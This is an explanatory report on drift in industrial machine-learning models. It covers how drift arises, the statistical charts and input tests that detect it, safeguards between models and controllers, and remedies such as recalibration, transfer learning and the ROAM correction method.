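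The system under test protects a simulated version of the SWaT treatment plant by repeatedly changing its network addresses, which confuses intruders but can also disturb the controllers. A digital twin forecasts the physical effect of each change and blocks any that might push a tank level or the water's acidity outside its limits. The researchers made the twin outdated by altering its pump and valve while leaving the simulated plant unchanged. In a real plant, the equipment would wear while the twin stayed the same, but the mismatch would be similar.

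| Error built into the twin | Process deviation from its target (mean squared) | Limit violations in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.048 | 0 |
| Pump 5% less efficient | 0.062 | 0 |
| Pump 10% less efficient | 0.089 | 1 |
| Valve friction 15% higher | 0.134 | 3 |
| Combined | 0.178 | 5 |

With the 10% pump error, the typical deviation rose by 36%. The mean squared deviation rose by 85%, a larger figure because squaring magnifies increases. In the combined case, the typical deviation nearly doubled.

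The violation counts are less convincing than the deviations. A difference between one violation and none could easily be chance. Even if the five violations in the combined case happened in five separate runs, Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.056. According to the paper, the twin needs retraining once drift passes about 15%, but the pump tests stop at 10%.

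The outdated twin also weakened security. It blocked more of the address changes, and the system flagged 78.3% of an intruder's stray probes in the combined case, down from 94.2%. An operator would have seen fewer alerts and could have mistaken the drop for a quieter network.

### Gas sensors whose drift improved the scores

A gas-sensor dataset shows that drift can also make a model look better than it is. Metal-oxide gas sensors respond differently as they age and as gases contaminate them. In 2013 Vergara and colleagues published 18,000 recordings of ten gases, made over 16 months with 72 such sensors in a laboratory wind tunnel. At least 17 later papers used the recordings to test methods for telling gases apart.

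Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2021), in *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations*, checked when each recording was made. The gases had gone through the tunnel in separate batches, often weeks apart, and never in alternation. A sensor's resting signal drifts over the months, so it indicates the date of a recording and therefore which gas was used.

A simple classifier identified the gas correctly 94.3% of the time from the first tenth of a second of each recording, even though the gas didn't enter the tunnel until after 20 seconds. Guessing would have been right about 10% of the time.

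Engineers usually correct for this kind of drift by subtracting each sensor's starting value. After this correction, the classifier could only guess at the first instant, but within five seconds it was again clearly better than chance, even though no gas had arrived yet. The sensors also drifted during each recording, and they did so differently from one batch to the next.

Dennler and colleagues then looked for a part of the data that drift had affected less. They kept three gases recorded close together in time, dropped the sensor type that drifted most and switched to a different group of sensors. After they subtracted the starting values, accuracy was only slightly above chance (one in three) until the gas was released, then rose to a little over 60%. The same kind of classifier had reached nearly 100% on the full dataset.

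The difference of 40 percentage points is not a measure of accuracy lost to drift. The second group of sensors stood to one side of the gas stream, which may have made the task harder, and the dataset doesn't show how quickly a classifier gets worse as its sensors age. It does show that when training and test data are split at random, a model can score well by identifying when the data was recorded. The shuffled sintering test carries a similar risk, as would a maintenance model whose examples of pump failure all came from one summer.

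### Where the 91% figure comes from

Writers on model drift often cite a finding that 91% of machine-learning models get worse over time. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) paired four standard types of model with each of 32 datasets and observed degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs.

None of the datasets came from an industrial plant. Fifteen recorded flight delays at US airports and 11 recorded share prices. Four covered waiting times at hospital clinics, and the remaining two were the temperature and humidity in Basel. The researchers trained each model on one year of data and tested it after a random interval. They replayed recorded data for this, in 20,000 simulated deployments, and calculated a relative error:

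$$E_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\text{MSE some time after training}}{\text{MSE at the time of training}}$$

A ratio of 2 means that the mean squared error has doubled. The paper doesn't give the threshold above which a pair counted as degraded, so the 91% figure shows how often models got worse but not by how much.

The 128 pairs are also not fully independent of one another. A snowstorm can delay flights at several airports, and a market crash lowers most share prices together. Airports and shares make up 26 of the 32 datasets.

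Share prices are a particularly poor guide to how a model will perform in a plant. Two of the four model types use decision trees, which can hardly predict a value higher than any in their training data, so these models are bound to fail if a share doubles in price. A reactor temperature, by contrast, stays near its set point because a controller holds it there.

The choice of datasets could also make the 91% figure too low for industrial plants. Vela and colleagues left out data with abrupt changes in the quantity being predicted, because they wanted to study models that fail while everything looks normal. Plants do have abrupt changes, such as a recalibrated sensor or a new product grade. The true share for industrial models could be higher or lower than 91%, and we can't tell which from this study.

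On one weather dataset, a neural network was accurate for a year and then got much worse, while a simple linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate for several years. Some models kept a steady median error while their worst errors grew. A neural network trained on only three months of weather data had higher seasonal peaks in error than one trained on a full year.

Vela and colleagues conclude that this "AI aging" is a separate phenomenon from drift in the data. That goes too far. For a fixed model $f$, the average error is

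$$\sum_{x,y} L\big(f(x), y\big)\,P(x,y)$$

where $L$ is the penalty for predicting $f(x)$ when the truth is $y$. If $f$ stays the same and the average error grows, $P(x,y)$ must have changed. The experiments do show that some models tolerate a change that ruins others, and that a graph of the target can look calm while its relation to the inputs shifts.

### Which losses were sudden, and which were recoverable?

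The lockdown was the only sudden change with a known date. It affected forecasts immediately, and updating removed most of the effect within weeks. The sintering plant drifted gradually, with occasional jumps, and one self-updating model there stayed close to its original accuracy. Nobody tried to repair the twin in the *BALLAST* simulation. *BALLAST* estimates that a repair would take two to four days of further training, but does not measure this.

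How quickly a model can recover depends heavily on how quickly it receives true values. Ten true values take five hours to arrive in half-hourly electricity data. In a plant that sends three samples a day to the laboratory, they take more than three days, and the model may still be controlling the process during that time. The French results are therefore close to a best case for recovery, even though the change was extreme.

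Published cases probably overstate the typical loss. If 20 plants use similar models, and the error triples at two of them and stays the same at the rest, the average error grows by only 20%. But the two bad cases make interesting papers, and a reader who sees only those will expect errors to triple. EDF's researchers wrote about the lockdown because it was a crisis. Zhao and colleagues were presenting a method for coping with drift, so they needed data that drifts, and their method looks best when other methods do badly.

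There is also a bias toward underreporting losses. A company has little reason to announce that its own model has failed, and it can't publish a loss it can't measure. None of these studies tested a predictive-maintenance model, the use in which ground truth is scarcest, so losses there could be large but unmeasured.

### Can anyone trace an outage to drift?

None of these studies connects a loss of accuracy to an outage. Making that connection would require the model's logged predictions, the true values that came in later, and some reason to think that a better prediction would have changed what people did.

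The failure of MISO's state estimator before the 2003 blackout is only a partial precedent, because no trained model had drifted. The Task Force could also tell almost to the minute when the estimator failed, because it visibly failed to find a usable solution.

A drifted model keeps producing plausible answers. If a soft sensor reads 3 ppm too low and a batch goes to waste, investigators may blame the feedstock. If a maintenance model misses a worn bearing, they may blame the bearing. Both explanations would be correct but incomplete, so an incident report that doesn't mention drift is weak evidence that drift played no part.

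## How can drift be detected in a running plant?

A plant can check a model's predictions against laboratory results, compare recent readings with the training data, or estimate the model's accuracy when no ground truth is available. None of these methods catches every kind of drift.

### Control charts for the prediction error

A control chart is a rule for deciding when a series of measurements has changed by more than its usual scatter. To use one on a soft sensor, engineers choose a period in which the model worked well and calculate the mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$ of its errors. They then put each new error $e$, the laboratory result minus the estimate, on a standard scale:

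$$z = \frac{e - \mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

A Shewhart chart raises an alarm when $z$ is above 3 or below −3. If the errors follow a bell curve, an unchanged model has a 0.00135 probability of crossing each limit by chance, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, so a false alarm comes about once in 370 results.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds the errors up, so several moderately high results in a row can raise an alarm even if none of them is extreme. It has one sum for high errors and one for low errors, and both start at zero:

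$$C^+_i = \max(0,\; C^+_{i-1} + z_i - k)$$
$$C^-_i = \max(0,\; C^-_{i-1} - z_i - k)$$

The chart raises an alarm when either sum passes a threshold $h$. Subtracting the reference value $k$ pulls the sums back towards zero while the model is accurate. Common choices are $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends setting $k$ to half the shift $\delta$ that the plant wants to catch. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, traces this rule to a test that weighs two hypotheses after every result. If a shift has moved the centre of the bell curve from 0 to $\delta$, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for one result is

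$$\log \frac{p_\delta(z)}{p_0(z)} = \delta\left(z - \frac{\delta}{2}\right)$$

Any result above $\delta/2$ is therefore evidence of a shift, and the CUSUM chart adds up this evidence.

In the feedstock example, the true impurity is 3 ppm above the estimate and laboratory results scatter with a standard deviation of 2 ppm, so $z$ averages 1.5. Six invented results could look like this:

| Laboratory result | $z$ | $C^+$ |
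|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 2.3 | 6.5 |

The CUSUM chart raises an alarm at the sixth result. The Shewhart chart stays silent, because no single result reaches 3.

### How long the charts take

Statisticians compare charts by their average run length, the average number of results before an alarm. JMP, which makes statistics software, gives 370 for an unchanged process on a Shewhart chart and 465 on a CUSUM chart with the usual settings. For a shift of one standard deviation, the figures are 44 and 10.4. The other two rows in this table follow from the same bell curve, and the times assume one laboratory result every 8 hours:

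| Shift in the error | Shewhart chart | CUSUM chart |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 results, about 4 months | 465 results, about 5 months |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 results, about 15 days | 10.4 results, about 3.5 days |
| 1.5 standard deviations | 15 results, 5 days | about 6 results, 2 days |
| 4 standard deviations | 1.2 results, about 10 hours | 2 results, about 16 hours |

In the feedstock example, a shift of one standard deviation is 2 ppm, which uses up the whole margin between the target of 50 and the limit of 52. A plant with only a Shewhart chart would sell product with no margin for an average of 15 days before the alarm. The CUSUM chart detects this shift much faster and has fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is better for large jumps, because a CUSUM chart that starts from zero can raise an alarm on the first result only if $z$ is above 5.5. A plant can run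 both on the same results, although it will then get false alarms from both.

Slow drift is harder to catch. Fouling in the heat exchanger raised the error by 0.05 ppm a day and took the product to its limit after 40 days. A CUSUM chart would usually raise an alarm within about a month, but more than a third of the time a Shewhart chart would raise no alarm by day 40.

These figures assume that engineers know $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ exactly, which SigmaXL warns is unlikely in practice. A common mistake is to take $\sigma_0$ from the training data, where errors are smaller than in service. If an engineer uses 1.5 ppm when the true figure is 2 ppm, the limits of the Shewhart chart are at 2.25 standard deviations, and false alarms come about every two weeks instead of every four months. A CUSUM chart also gives extra false alarms when successive errors are similar, because it adds them up as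 if each were new evidence.

An error chart can show the effect of either kind of drift, but only where the plant collects true values. If the laboratory samples only grade A, the chart can't show that the model has failed on grade B. It also can't show data drift that hasn't yet made the model less accurate. A CUSUM chart for the mean is slow to detect errors that grow in both directions, for example from ±1 to ±4 ppm, so engineers may want a second chart for the size of the errors. True values for rare events also take a long time to collect, and a site with two pump failures a year would need five years to collect ten results.

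### A test on a simulated metal printer

*A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reports detection delays for a simulated machine that builds parts by melting steel with a laser. A neural network predicts the temperature and depth of the molten pool, and a controller uses these predictions to set the laser's power. To make the process drift, the researchers replaced 7.3% of the steel with a different grade over 200 time steps.

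The detector needs ground truth, which in this process arrives at the next time step. For every new measurement, the software calculates a gradient, which shows how the network's parameters would have to change to reduce the error. While the model fits the process, the gradients scatter around a stable average. After the process changes, they tend to shift in the same direction. The software smooths the gradients and raises an alarm when they are too far from their usual average. This can reveal a change in one of several outputs, such as the pool's depth, that a single overall error figure might hide.

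In one run, the alarm came 239 steps after the steel began to change. In another, where the controller also had to keep the pool's depth within limits, it took about 300. Each step is one control interval of 35.5 milliseconds, so the delays were about 8 and 11 seconds. At three laboratory results a day, 239 results would take 80 days, so the same number of steps can mean a much longer delay in a plant where true values arrive less often.

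The first run had another alarm about 2,700 steps after the steel had stopped changing. The nozzle had been rising as the part grew, and the researchers think the model was then operating outside the range of the data used for its last update, which is data drift. The alarm was useful because another update made the model more accurate, but an engineer who blamed another change in the steel would have been wrong about the cause. The second run had three alarms for one change of material. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their detector does not explicitly distinguish data drift from concept drift.

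They also simulated a simpler system with two abrupt changes, 30 times for each way of updating the model. The alarm for the first change came after seven steps. How well the detector worked after that depended on the update:

- When the software adjusted only a small set of added parameters, the detector never missed the second change, and 3 of the 30 runs had false alarms after it.
- When the software retrained the whole network, the detector missed the second change in 9 runs. Seven runs had false alarms before that change.
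- When the software adjusted only the network's last layer, 23 runs had false alarms after the second change.

A plant therefore can't assume that a detector that worked with the old model will work with the new one. In the example run, setting new alarm limits also took 700 steps after each update. At three laboratory results a day, that would take almost eight months, so a plant that gets ground truth slowly needs a simpler chart that it can set up from fewer results.

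### Comparing recent readings with the training data

To check the inputs for drift, engineers choose a reference set, usually from the training data, and a window of recent readings, such as the last day's. Software measures the difference between the two sets and raises an alarm when it passes a limit.

For a single sensor, engineers can measure the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov score, which Turrin and colleagues used on public datasets. They should set the limit on the score rather than on its statistical significance, because with enough data even a trivial difference is significant. With a week of readings in each set, at one a minute, a score of 0.02 is significant at the 5% level even if every reading is independent. They can find a better limit by calculating the score between past weeks in which the model was known to work.

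Testing sensors one at a time can miss a change in how they move together. Suppose that the pressures at the two ends of a pipe normally rise and fall together, and then start to vary independently over the same ranges. Both sensors still pass their own tests. Zhao and colleagues instead compared whole sets of readings from the sintering plant, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a similarity $s(a,b)$ that is 1 when two sets of readings are identical and close to 0 when they are very different. If $r$ and $r'$ come from the reference window and $c$ and $c'$ from the current one, then

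$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{s(r,r')} + \overline{s(c,c')} - 2\,\overline{s(r,c)}$$

where each bar means an average over all pairs. If the plant has changed, readings resemble others from their own window more than those from the other window, and the result rises above zero.

Each window covered five production cycles, or about ten hours. Zhao and colleagues note that a shorter window may trigger too many updates and a longer one delays the response. They don't report a detection delay or a false-alarm rate. To measure either, they would have needed a record of when the ore or equipment changed.

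The study contains indirect evidence that watching the inputs helped. A version of the model that updated only after a change in the inputs was almost as accurate as the full system. A version without those updates, which adjusted only when delayed laboratory results showed growing errors, was clearly worse. This suggests that in this plant the inputs often changed along with the relationship the model had learned. But more frequent updates might have helped regardless of what triggered them. A comparison with updates on a fixed schedule would settle this.

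The choice of reference data matters most when drift is slow. If a thermometer drifts by 0.1 °C a month and software compares each month with the last, the difference stays at 0.1 °C. If the software compares each month with the training data instead, the difference reaches 1.2 °C after a year. Zhao and colleagues keep the same reference window until they update the model, which avoids part of this problem.

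Input checks miss concept drift that doesn't change the readings, such as a switch to the new feedstock while the feed rate stays at 22.5 tonnes an hour. They also raise alarms for harmless data drift, such as higher feed rates in a busy month.

### Estimating accuracy without ground truth

Engineers can combine old laboratory results with new readings to estimate how accurate a model is now. Suppose that the soft sensor's average error was 1 ppm at feed rates below 23 tonnes an hour and 2 ppm above. If $e_b$ is the old error in range $b$, the estimate for today is

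$$\hat{E} = \sum_b e_b\,P_{\text{now}}(b)$$

where $P_{\text{now}}(b)$ is the share of time that the plant now spends in that range. If the plant used to run below 23 for 80% of the time and now does so for only 30%, the estimated error rises from 1.2 to 1.7 ppm. Unlike a plain comparison of inputs, this shows whether a change in the readings is likely to matter.

The method assumes that the error in each range is the same as before, but concept drift changes that error. With the new feedstock, the real error grows by 3 ppm while the estimate stays the same. The method also has no past error to use for 30 tonnes an hour, because the laboratory has never tested a sample at that rate.

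Engineers can also train several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. At 30 tonnes an hour, a straight-line model might estimate 65 ppm and a curved one 70, which would prompt the engineer to take a sample. But at 22.5 tonnes an hour, the engineer gets no warning, because both models learned from the same old results and estimate 50 ppm when the true value is 53.

A model's own margin of error can fail in the same way. In the simpler system simulated by Chen and colleagues, the network gave a range meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. After each abrupt change, the ranges from a network that had not been updated almost never contained it, so an operator who relied on them would have trusted wrong predictions.

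### What a sensitive detector costs

A lower threshold catches drift sooner but raises more false alarms. For one of the two CUSUM sums, a standard approximation to the average run length is

$$\text{ARL} \approx \frac{e^{-2\Delta b} + 2\Delta b - 1}{2\Delta^2}, \qquad \Delta = \delta - k,\quad b = h + 1.166$$

Lowering $h$ from 5 to 4 cuts the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from about ten results to about eight, which saves 16 hours. But the average time between false alarms, counting alarms from both sums, falls from 155 days to 56.

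For one model, this may be acceptable. A company with 50 soft sensors would go from a false alarm every three days to almost one a day. If each model drifts once a year, about three in ten alarms are real at the higher threshold and about one in eight at the lower one. Operators have good reason to ignore alarms that are mostly false, as they do with those from a poor maintenance model. Drift rarely needs action within minutes, so these alarms can go to the engineer who maintains the model instead of the control room.

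Engineers can also make a chart more sensitive just for the periods when drift is most likely, by starting both sums partway to the threshold after a repair or an update. Any remaining problem then shows up sooner. In an example from SigmaXL, this head start cuts the delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 results to 6.4, while the average run before a false alarm shortens only from 465 results to 430.

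### Is it the sensor or the process?

An alarm signals that something has changed, but a faulty thermometer and a new feedstock can produce the same prediction error. The two causes need different remedies, because retraining a model on readings from a faulty thermometer builds the fault into the model.

The most direct check for drift is a second thermometer in the same pipe. If the readings rise together, the process has probably become hotter. If they move apart, one of them is wrong, and a third thermometer can show which. Thermometers that share a fault can still agree, for instance if a technician calibrated them all against the same bad standard.

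Where there is no second sensor, engineers can use the conservation of mass. Suppose that 22.5 tonnes of feed an hour leave the unit as 12.5 tonnes of product and 10 tonnes of by-product. If the feed meter starts to read 2 tonnes too high, the flows no longer add up. With a standard deviation of 0.3 tonnes in each meter, the normal scatter of the difference is

$$\sqrt{3} \times 0.3 \approx 0.5$$

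so a gap of 2 tonnes is far outside it. A contaminant in the feed leaves the balance intact, because the meters weigh it along with everything else. The balance doesn't show which meter is wrong, and a leak would also upset it, as would an intruder who falsified one reading.

Conservation of energy can separate a fouled heat exchanger from a faulty thermometer. Suppose that 10 kg of hot water a second enters at 80 °C and leaves at 60 °C, while 20 kg of cold water a second warms from 20 °C to 30 °C. The heat on each side is the flow times 4.18 times the change in temperature. With fouling, less heat crosses, and the water leaves at 64 °C and 28 °C. If instead the exchanger is clean and the thermometer at the hot outlet reads 4 °C too high, the screen also shows 64 °C, but the cold water still leaves at 30 °C:

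| Condition | Heat lost by the hot water | Heat gained by the cold water |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, all thermometers correct | 836 kW | 836 kW |
| Fouled, all thermometers correct | 669 kW | 669 kW |
| Clean, hot outlet reads 4 °C too high | 669 kW | 836 kW |

In practice some heat escapes to the surroundings, so engineers should compare the gap with its usual size instead of expecting zero.

Extra laboratory samples can confirm a suspected model error much sooner than the normal sampling schedule. The average of four samples has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{4} = 1$ ppm, so an error of 3 ppm is easy to detect. If staff take all four in one afternoon, they have the answer that evening instead of waiting about two days for the CUSUM chart. More samples don't help if the laboratory's own instrument has drifted, because every result is then off by the same amount and an accurate model appears wrong.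 Staff can check for this by sending half of one sample to another laboratory.

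## What should an operator do when a model has drifted?

The operator should first limit what the model can do to the process, then find out why it is wrong, and only then recalibrate, retrain, replace or retire it. Retraining first can make matters worse, though it is tempting because a computer can do it overnight.

### Limiting the model's influence

In the feedstock example, the soft sensor estimates 50 ppm, but the true impurity is 53, above the limit of 52. The quickest response is to leave the model alone and lower the controller's target to 47. The controller then cuts the feed rate until $2x + 5 = 47$, which gives 21 tonnes an hour and a true impurity of 50. The plant loses about 7% of its output while engineers investigate.

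Operators can also set limits in advance. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report on AI threats, recommends placing checks between the AI and the controller, according to Help Net Security. The checks would reject set points outside the equipment's limits, cap how fast values can change, flag anything outside the normal range, and require a person to approve safety-related changes.

A cap on the rate of change gives operators time to catch an error. If the feed rate can rise by at most 0.1 tonnes an hour in each hour, a mistaken increase from 22.5 to 24 tonnes an hour takes 15 hours, and the first laboratory result arrives within 12. But these checks only limit the damage. A feed rate of 22.5 would pass all of them, although it produces unsaleable product with the new feedstock.

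Human approval has to be selective. A soft sensor that updates every minute would generate 1,440 approval requests a day, and nobody would read them. A plant could let the model make small changes by itself and ask an operator to approve larger ones, with the latest laboratory result on the same screen.

Before a model drifts, the operator also needs to find out how to disconnect it. An AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor may each run part of the connection. Hoffman's report warns that no single party documents whether the combined system can send commands to the controllers.

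### Can the plant run without the model?

Switching off a model usually means going back to conventional control. In the feedstock example, the operator could fix the feed rate at 21 tonnes an hour, which keeps the impurity at 47 ppm with the old feedstock and 50 ppm with the new. Manual operation is more drastic, because staff run the process by hand without the central control system.

A survey suggests that few organisations could operate manually for long. In November 2026 the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, published *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a report to US policymakers. It cites a SANS survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours (reported by The IT Nerd, 2026, in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*).

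The figure comes from SANS's 2026 survey on the state of industrial security, described most fully in Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren’t so* (2026). Of the 696 practitioners surveyed, 15% said their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours without centralised SCADA or distributed control. Another 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% did not know. Excluding those who did not know, a quarter said they were fully capable.

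The survey was about losing the whole central control system, which is much worse than losing one model. A plant that switches off a soft sensor still has its screens, controllers and alarms. The 15% figure therefore underestimates how many plants could cope with a drifted model. The figure is more relevant to a plant that has built its control system around AI and no longer has a conventional version to return to.

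The 40% who did not know may be the more useful figure, because it points to a lack of testing. In the same survey, a separate, smaller group of security leaders were all confident that their plants would keep running if their IT were fully compromised. Yet these leaders required plant managers and frontline staff, who would run the process by hand, to take part in only 58% of their tabletop exercises. An earlier SANS Institute survey, from 2023, found that 56% of organisations had a documented plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity and had exercised it. The two results don't show a decline, because the surveys used different questions and an organisation can have a plan without being able to follow it for two days.

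SANS recommends testing such plans at least once a year with the operators who would run manual mode, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026). An operator can test the milder case more often by switching the model off for a shift. The test should include the laboratory, because if staff want a sample every two hours instead of every eight while the soft sensor is off, the laboratory has to analyse 12 samples a day instead of three.

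### Finding the cause

The remedy depends on why the model is wrong, and retraining suits only some of the causes.

| Cause | Suitable remedy | What happens if engineers only retrain |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor | Repair the sensor | The model learns the fault, then fails again after the repair |
| Recalibrated sensor | Correct the older readings or the model's constant | The model recovers, but only after weeks of new data |
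| Failing equipment | Repair the equipment | The model learns to treat the failure as normal |
| New feedstock or recipe | Recalibrate, then retrain if the change lasts | The model recovers, but may fail if the old feedstock returns |
| Tampering | Isolate the model and restore trusted data | The model learns from the intruder's data |

Operators can use maintenance records and a second sensor to tell most of these causes apart. Tampering is harder to identify because the person responsible doesn't record it.

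### Does an abrupt change mean an attack?

NSA's *AI Data Security* sheet gives a rule for telling drift from data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of a model's training data. Drift is the more likely cause if performance changes slowly, while an attack is more likely if it changes abruptly and dramatically, because intruders often want a quick and large effect.

This is a poor guide for a plant, because a new feedstock, a recalibrated thermometer and a retuned controller all cause abrupt changes, as the French lockdown did. NSA's own first example of a cause of drift, a change of units from miles to kilometres, is also abrupt.

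The rule is also unreliable because attacks are rare. Suppose a plant has 20 abrupt but innocent changes a year and one attack on its data in ten years. Even if every attack causes an abrupt change, only about one abrupt change in 200 comes from an attack. An attack could also cause a slow change, since a patient intruder could tamper with data gradually.

The operator should check whether anyone can explain the change. If the model's error jumps on the day a technician replaced a meter, and a hand-held instrument gives the same reading as the new meter, the technician's work is the likely cause. If the error jumps with no repair, delivery or change of settings on record, or changes slowly with no physical explanation, the security team should check who had access to the data.

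### Recalibrate first, retrain later

The smallest repair is to add a constant to the model's estimate. After each laboratory result, software compares the result with the uncorrected estimate from the time of sampling, and moves the correction $b$ part of the way towards the difference $e$:

$$b_{\text{new}} = b_{\text{old}} + \lambda\,(e - b_{\text{old}})$$

With $\lambda = 0.3$, four results remove 76% of a constant error on average. In the feedstock example, $b$ reaches about 2.3 ppm of the required 3 ppm. A larger $\lambda$ would correct the error sooner but would also pass more of the laboratory's scatter on to the controller.

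A constant correction is enough if the error is the same at every feed rate. If the slope has changed too, the correction will be accurate only near 22.5 tonnes an hour, so the model needs retraining.

Many companies retrain on a schedule. This is simple and needs no drift detector, but with monthly retraining, a plant change on a random day leaves the model out of date for about 15 days on average. If the plant changes only once a year, most of the 12 retrainings are unnecessary, and each could introduce a mistake.

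Triggered retraining starts when a detector raises an alarm, so it can respond sooner, but at that point there is very little data about the new conditions. A CUSUM chart would detect the new feedstock after about six laboratory results, which are enough to estimate one constant but far too few to retrain a neural network with thousands of parameters. It is therefore sensible to recalibrate as soon as the cause is clear and retrain when enough results have accumulated.

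### Transfer learning at a power plant

Transfer learning reduces the amount of new data needed for retraining. Engineers start from the old model's parameters and adjust some or all of them, instead of training a new model from scratch.

Ashraf and colleagues compared three ways of doing this for the 660 MW power plant whose January models failed in April. The models use six temperatures and two oxygen readings to estimate the drop in flue-gas pressure across an air preheater, which warms incoming air with hot exhaust gas. One model was trained on two five-day batches of data and the other on two eight-day batches.

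An update began when the average daily error had been more than twice the original test error three times in a row. Both models crossed that line between 7 and 10 April. The researchers then updated each model with the batch in which it failed and the batch before it. They adjusted either the network's last layer, or all its layers, or a group of networks whose predictions they combined. The table shows the typical error (RMSE) on the remaining April data:

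| Batch length | Original test error | Last layer | All layers | Combined networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0.0381 | 0.0400 | 0.0674 | 0.0564 |
| 8 days | 0.0385 | 0.0537 | 0.0384 | 0.0652 |

Adjusting all the layers restored the original accuracy with eight-day batches, and adjusting only the last layer nearly restored it with five-day batches. The combined networks' error with five-day batches was about 40% higher than the last-layer method's, although the paper's text recommends them for batches of that length.

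The pattern makes sense, because a small amount of data can support changes to only a few parameters. But it comes from one model failure at one plant, so it is weak evidence for a general rule. The plant's data also changed from ten-minute averages in January to eight-minute averages in April. Ashraf and colleagues suggest that this contributed to the failure. If so, the updates corrected for a change in data collection as well as for drift.

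Tuning and training the original models took less than 20 minutes, but collecting two batches of data took 10 or 16 days, even though this plant had an instrument that measured the true pressure drop continuously. A plant that depends on laboratory samples would get only 30 true values in 10 days.

### ROAM: correcting the model from outside

Engineers can also leave a model unchanged and correct its output. Zong and colleagues do this with ROAM (Reasoning-Driven Open Adaptation for Specialist Models), which uses a language model to infer from shift logs and maintenance records why a soft sensor is wrong.

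ROAM considers five causes of drift: a fixed offset in a sensor, a proportional sensor error, a hidden change in load, a change in how fast the process responds, and a change in the relation between the readings and the output. At the start of each new operating period, the language model reads the records and some numerical signs of trouble. For each cause, it gives a direction $d$ between −1 and 1, a strength $s$ between 0 and 1, and a confidence. ROAM's starting estimate for that cause is $d \times s$. When the confidence is low, ROAM gives more weight to later evidence.

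The language model then drops out. As the plant runs, ordinary statistical updates revise the guess using new readings and the true values that arrive after a delay. In simplified form, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat{y} = \hat{y}_0 + \gamma\,\alpha\,c$$

where $\hat{y}_0$ is the soft sensor's own estimate and $c$ is the proposed correction. The factor $\alpha$ is small when the evidence is weak, and $\gamma$ is small when the evidence is uncertain or the plant is far from any condition ROAM has learned. If $c$ is 3 ppm, $\alpha$ is 0.6 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the estimate moves from 50 to 50.9. With no good evidence the correction shrinks towards zero, which leaves the original model in charge. (The published formula for $\gamma$ can go below zero, which would reverse the correction, so anyone who copies it should add a floor.)

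Zong and colleagues tested ROAM on a simulated penicillin fermentation and on scenarios based on a 50-metre thickener in Nanjing, a tank in which solids settle out of mining waste. The soft sensor had trained only on normal operation. "Hidden" changes, such as a failure in the dosing of the chemical that makes solids settle, barely show in the readings. "Visible" changes, such as a sustained high load, do. These are the average errors in the thickener for one type of neural network, on the paper's scale:

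| Method | Hidden changes | Visible changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 22.96 | 0.67 |
| Retrain the last layer | 22.57 | 0.55 |
| Retrain all layers | 22.90 | 0.48 |
| ROAM without the language model | 18.47 | 0.56 |
| ROAM | 18.33 | 0.55 |
| ROAM without its two safety factors | 5.31 | 0.73 |

ROAM reduced the error on hidden changes by 20%, while retraining hardly helped. But 97% of that improvement remained when the researchers removed the language model. In a third group of tests, on sensor faults, about four-fifths of the improvement remained. The statistical updates therefore produced most of the improvement, and the results are weak evidence that ROAM does better than retraining because it reads the logs.

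The logs might matter more where true values are scarce. In a plant with three laboratory results a day, operators could go hours with only the language model's guess about the cause. Both the language model and a simple rule that searches the maintenance log for the word "recalibrated" would be worth testing there.

The safety factors greatly limit the improvement on hidden changes. Without them, the error on hidden changes fell by 77%, but the error on visible changes rose above that of the unchanged model. On these tests alone, the large gain would be worth the small loss. The case for keeping the factors is that they limit corrections in situations nobody has tested, but the experiment can't show how often those situations occur.

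Even the full system leaves most of the hidden error in place. It needs a person or event to mark the start of a new operating period, and it becomes less effective when several things change drastically at once. The paper doesn't report how much labelled data the models were retrained on, so a plant should repeat the comparison on its own data before it rules out retraining.

Zong and colleagues are only partly right to argue that ROAM preserves a model's validation because the model's parameters never change. If a controller acts on the corrected estimate, the plant depends on both the model and the correction, so engineers have to validate them together.

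### How retraining can do harm

Frequent retraining can make a model treat a developing failure as normal. Suppose a pump's vibration starts at 2 mm/s and grows by 5% a month as a bearing wears. A monitor raises an alarm when vibration is 50% above the average in its training data. If the monitor keeps its original data, it raises the alarm in the ninth month, when vibration passes 3 mm/s. If engineers retrain it every month on the previous month's readings, vibration is never more than about 5% above the new average, and it reaches 3.6 mm/s after a year without an alarm.

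Retraining a network on new data can also make it less accurate on conditions it used to handle well, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Ashraf and colleagues warn that adjusting all the layers increases this risk. They didn't test their updated models on the January data, so their figures don't show how much accuracy the models lost on it.

The usual remedy is to mix old data with new, but this fails if the model can't tell them apart. Suppose engineers retrain the soft sensor on equal amounts of data from the old feedstock, where $y = 2x + 5$, and the new one, where $y = 2x + 8$. If the range of feed rates was the same for both, the model learns

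$$y = 2x + 6.5$$

and is wrong by 1.5 ppm with either. The model needs the feedstock as an input, or the plant needs two versions and a reliable way to choose between them. A delivery record may be enough.

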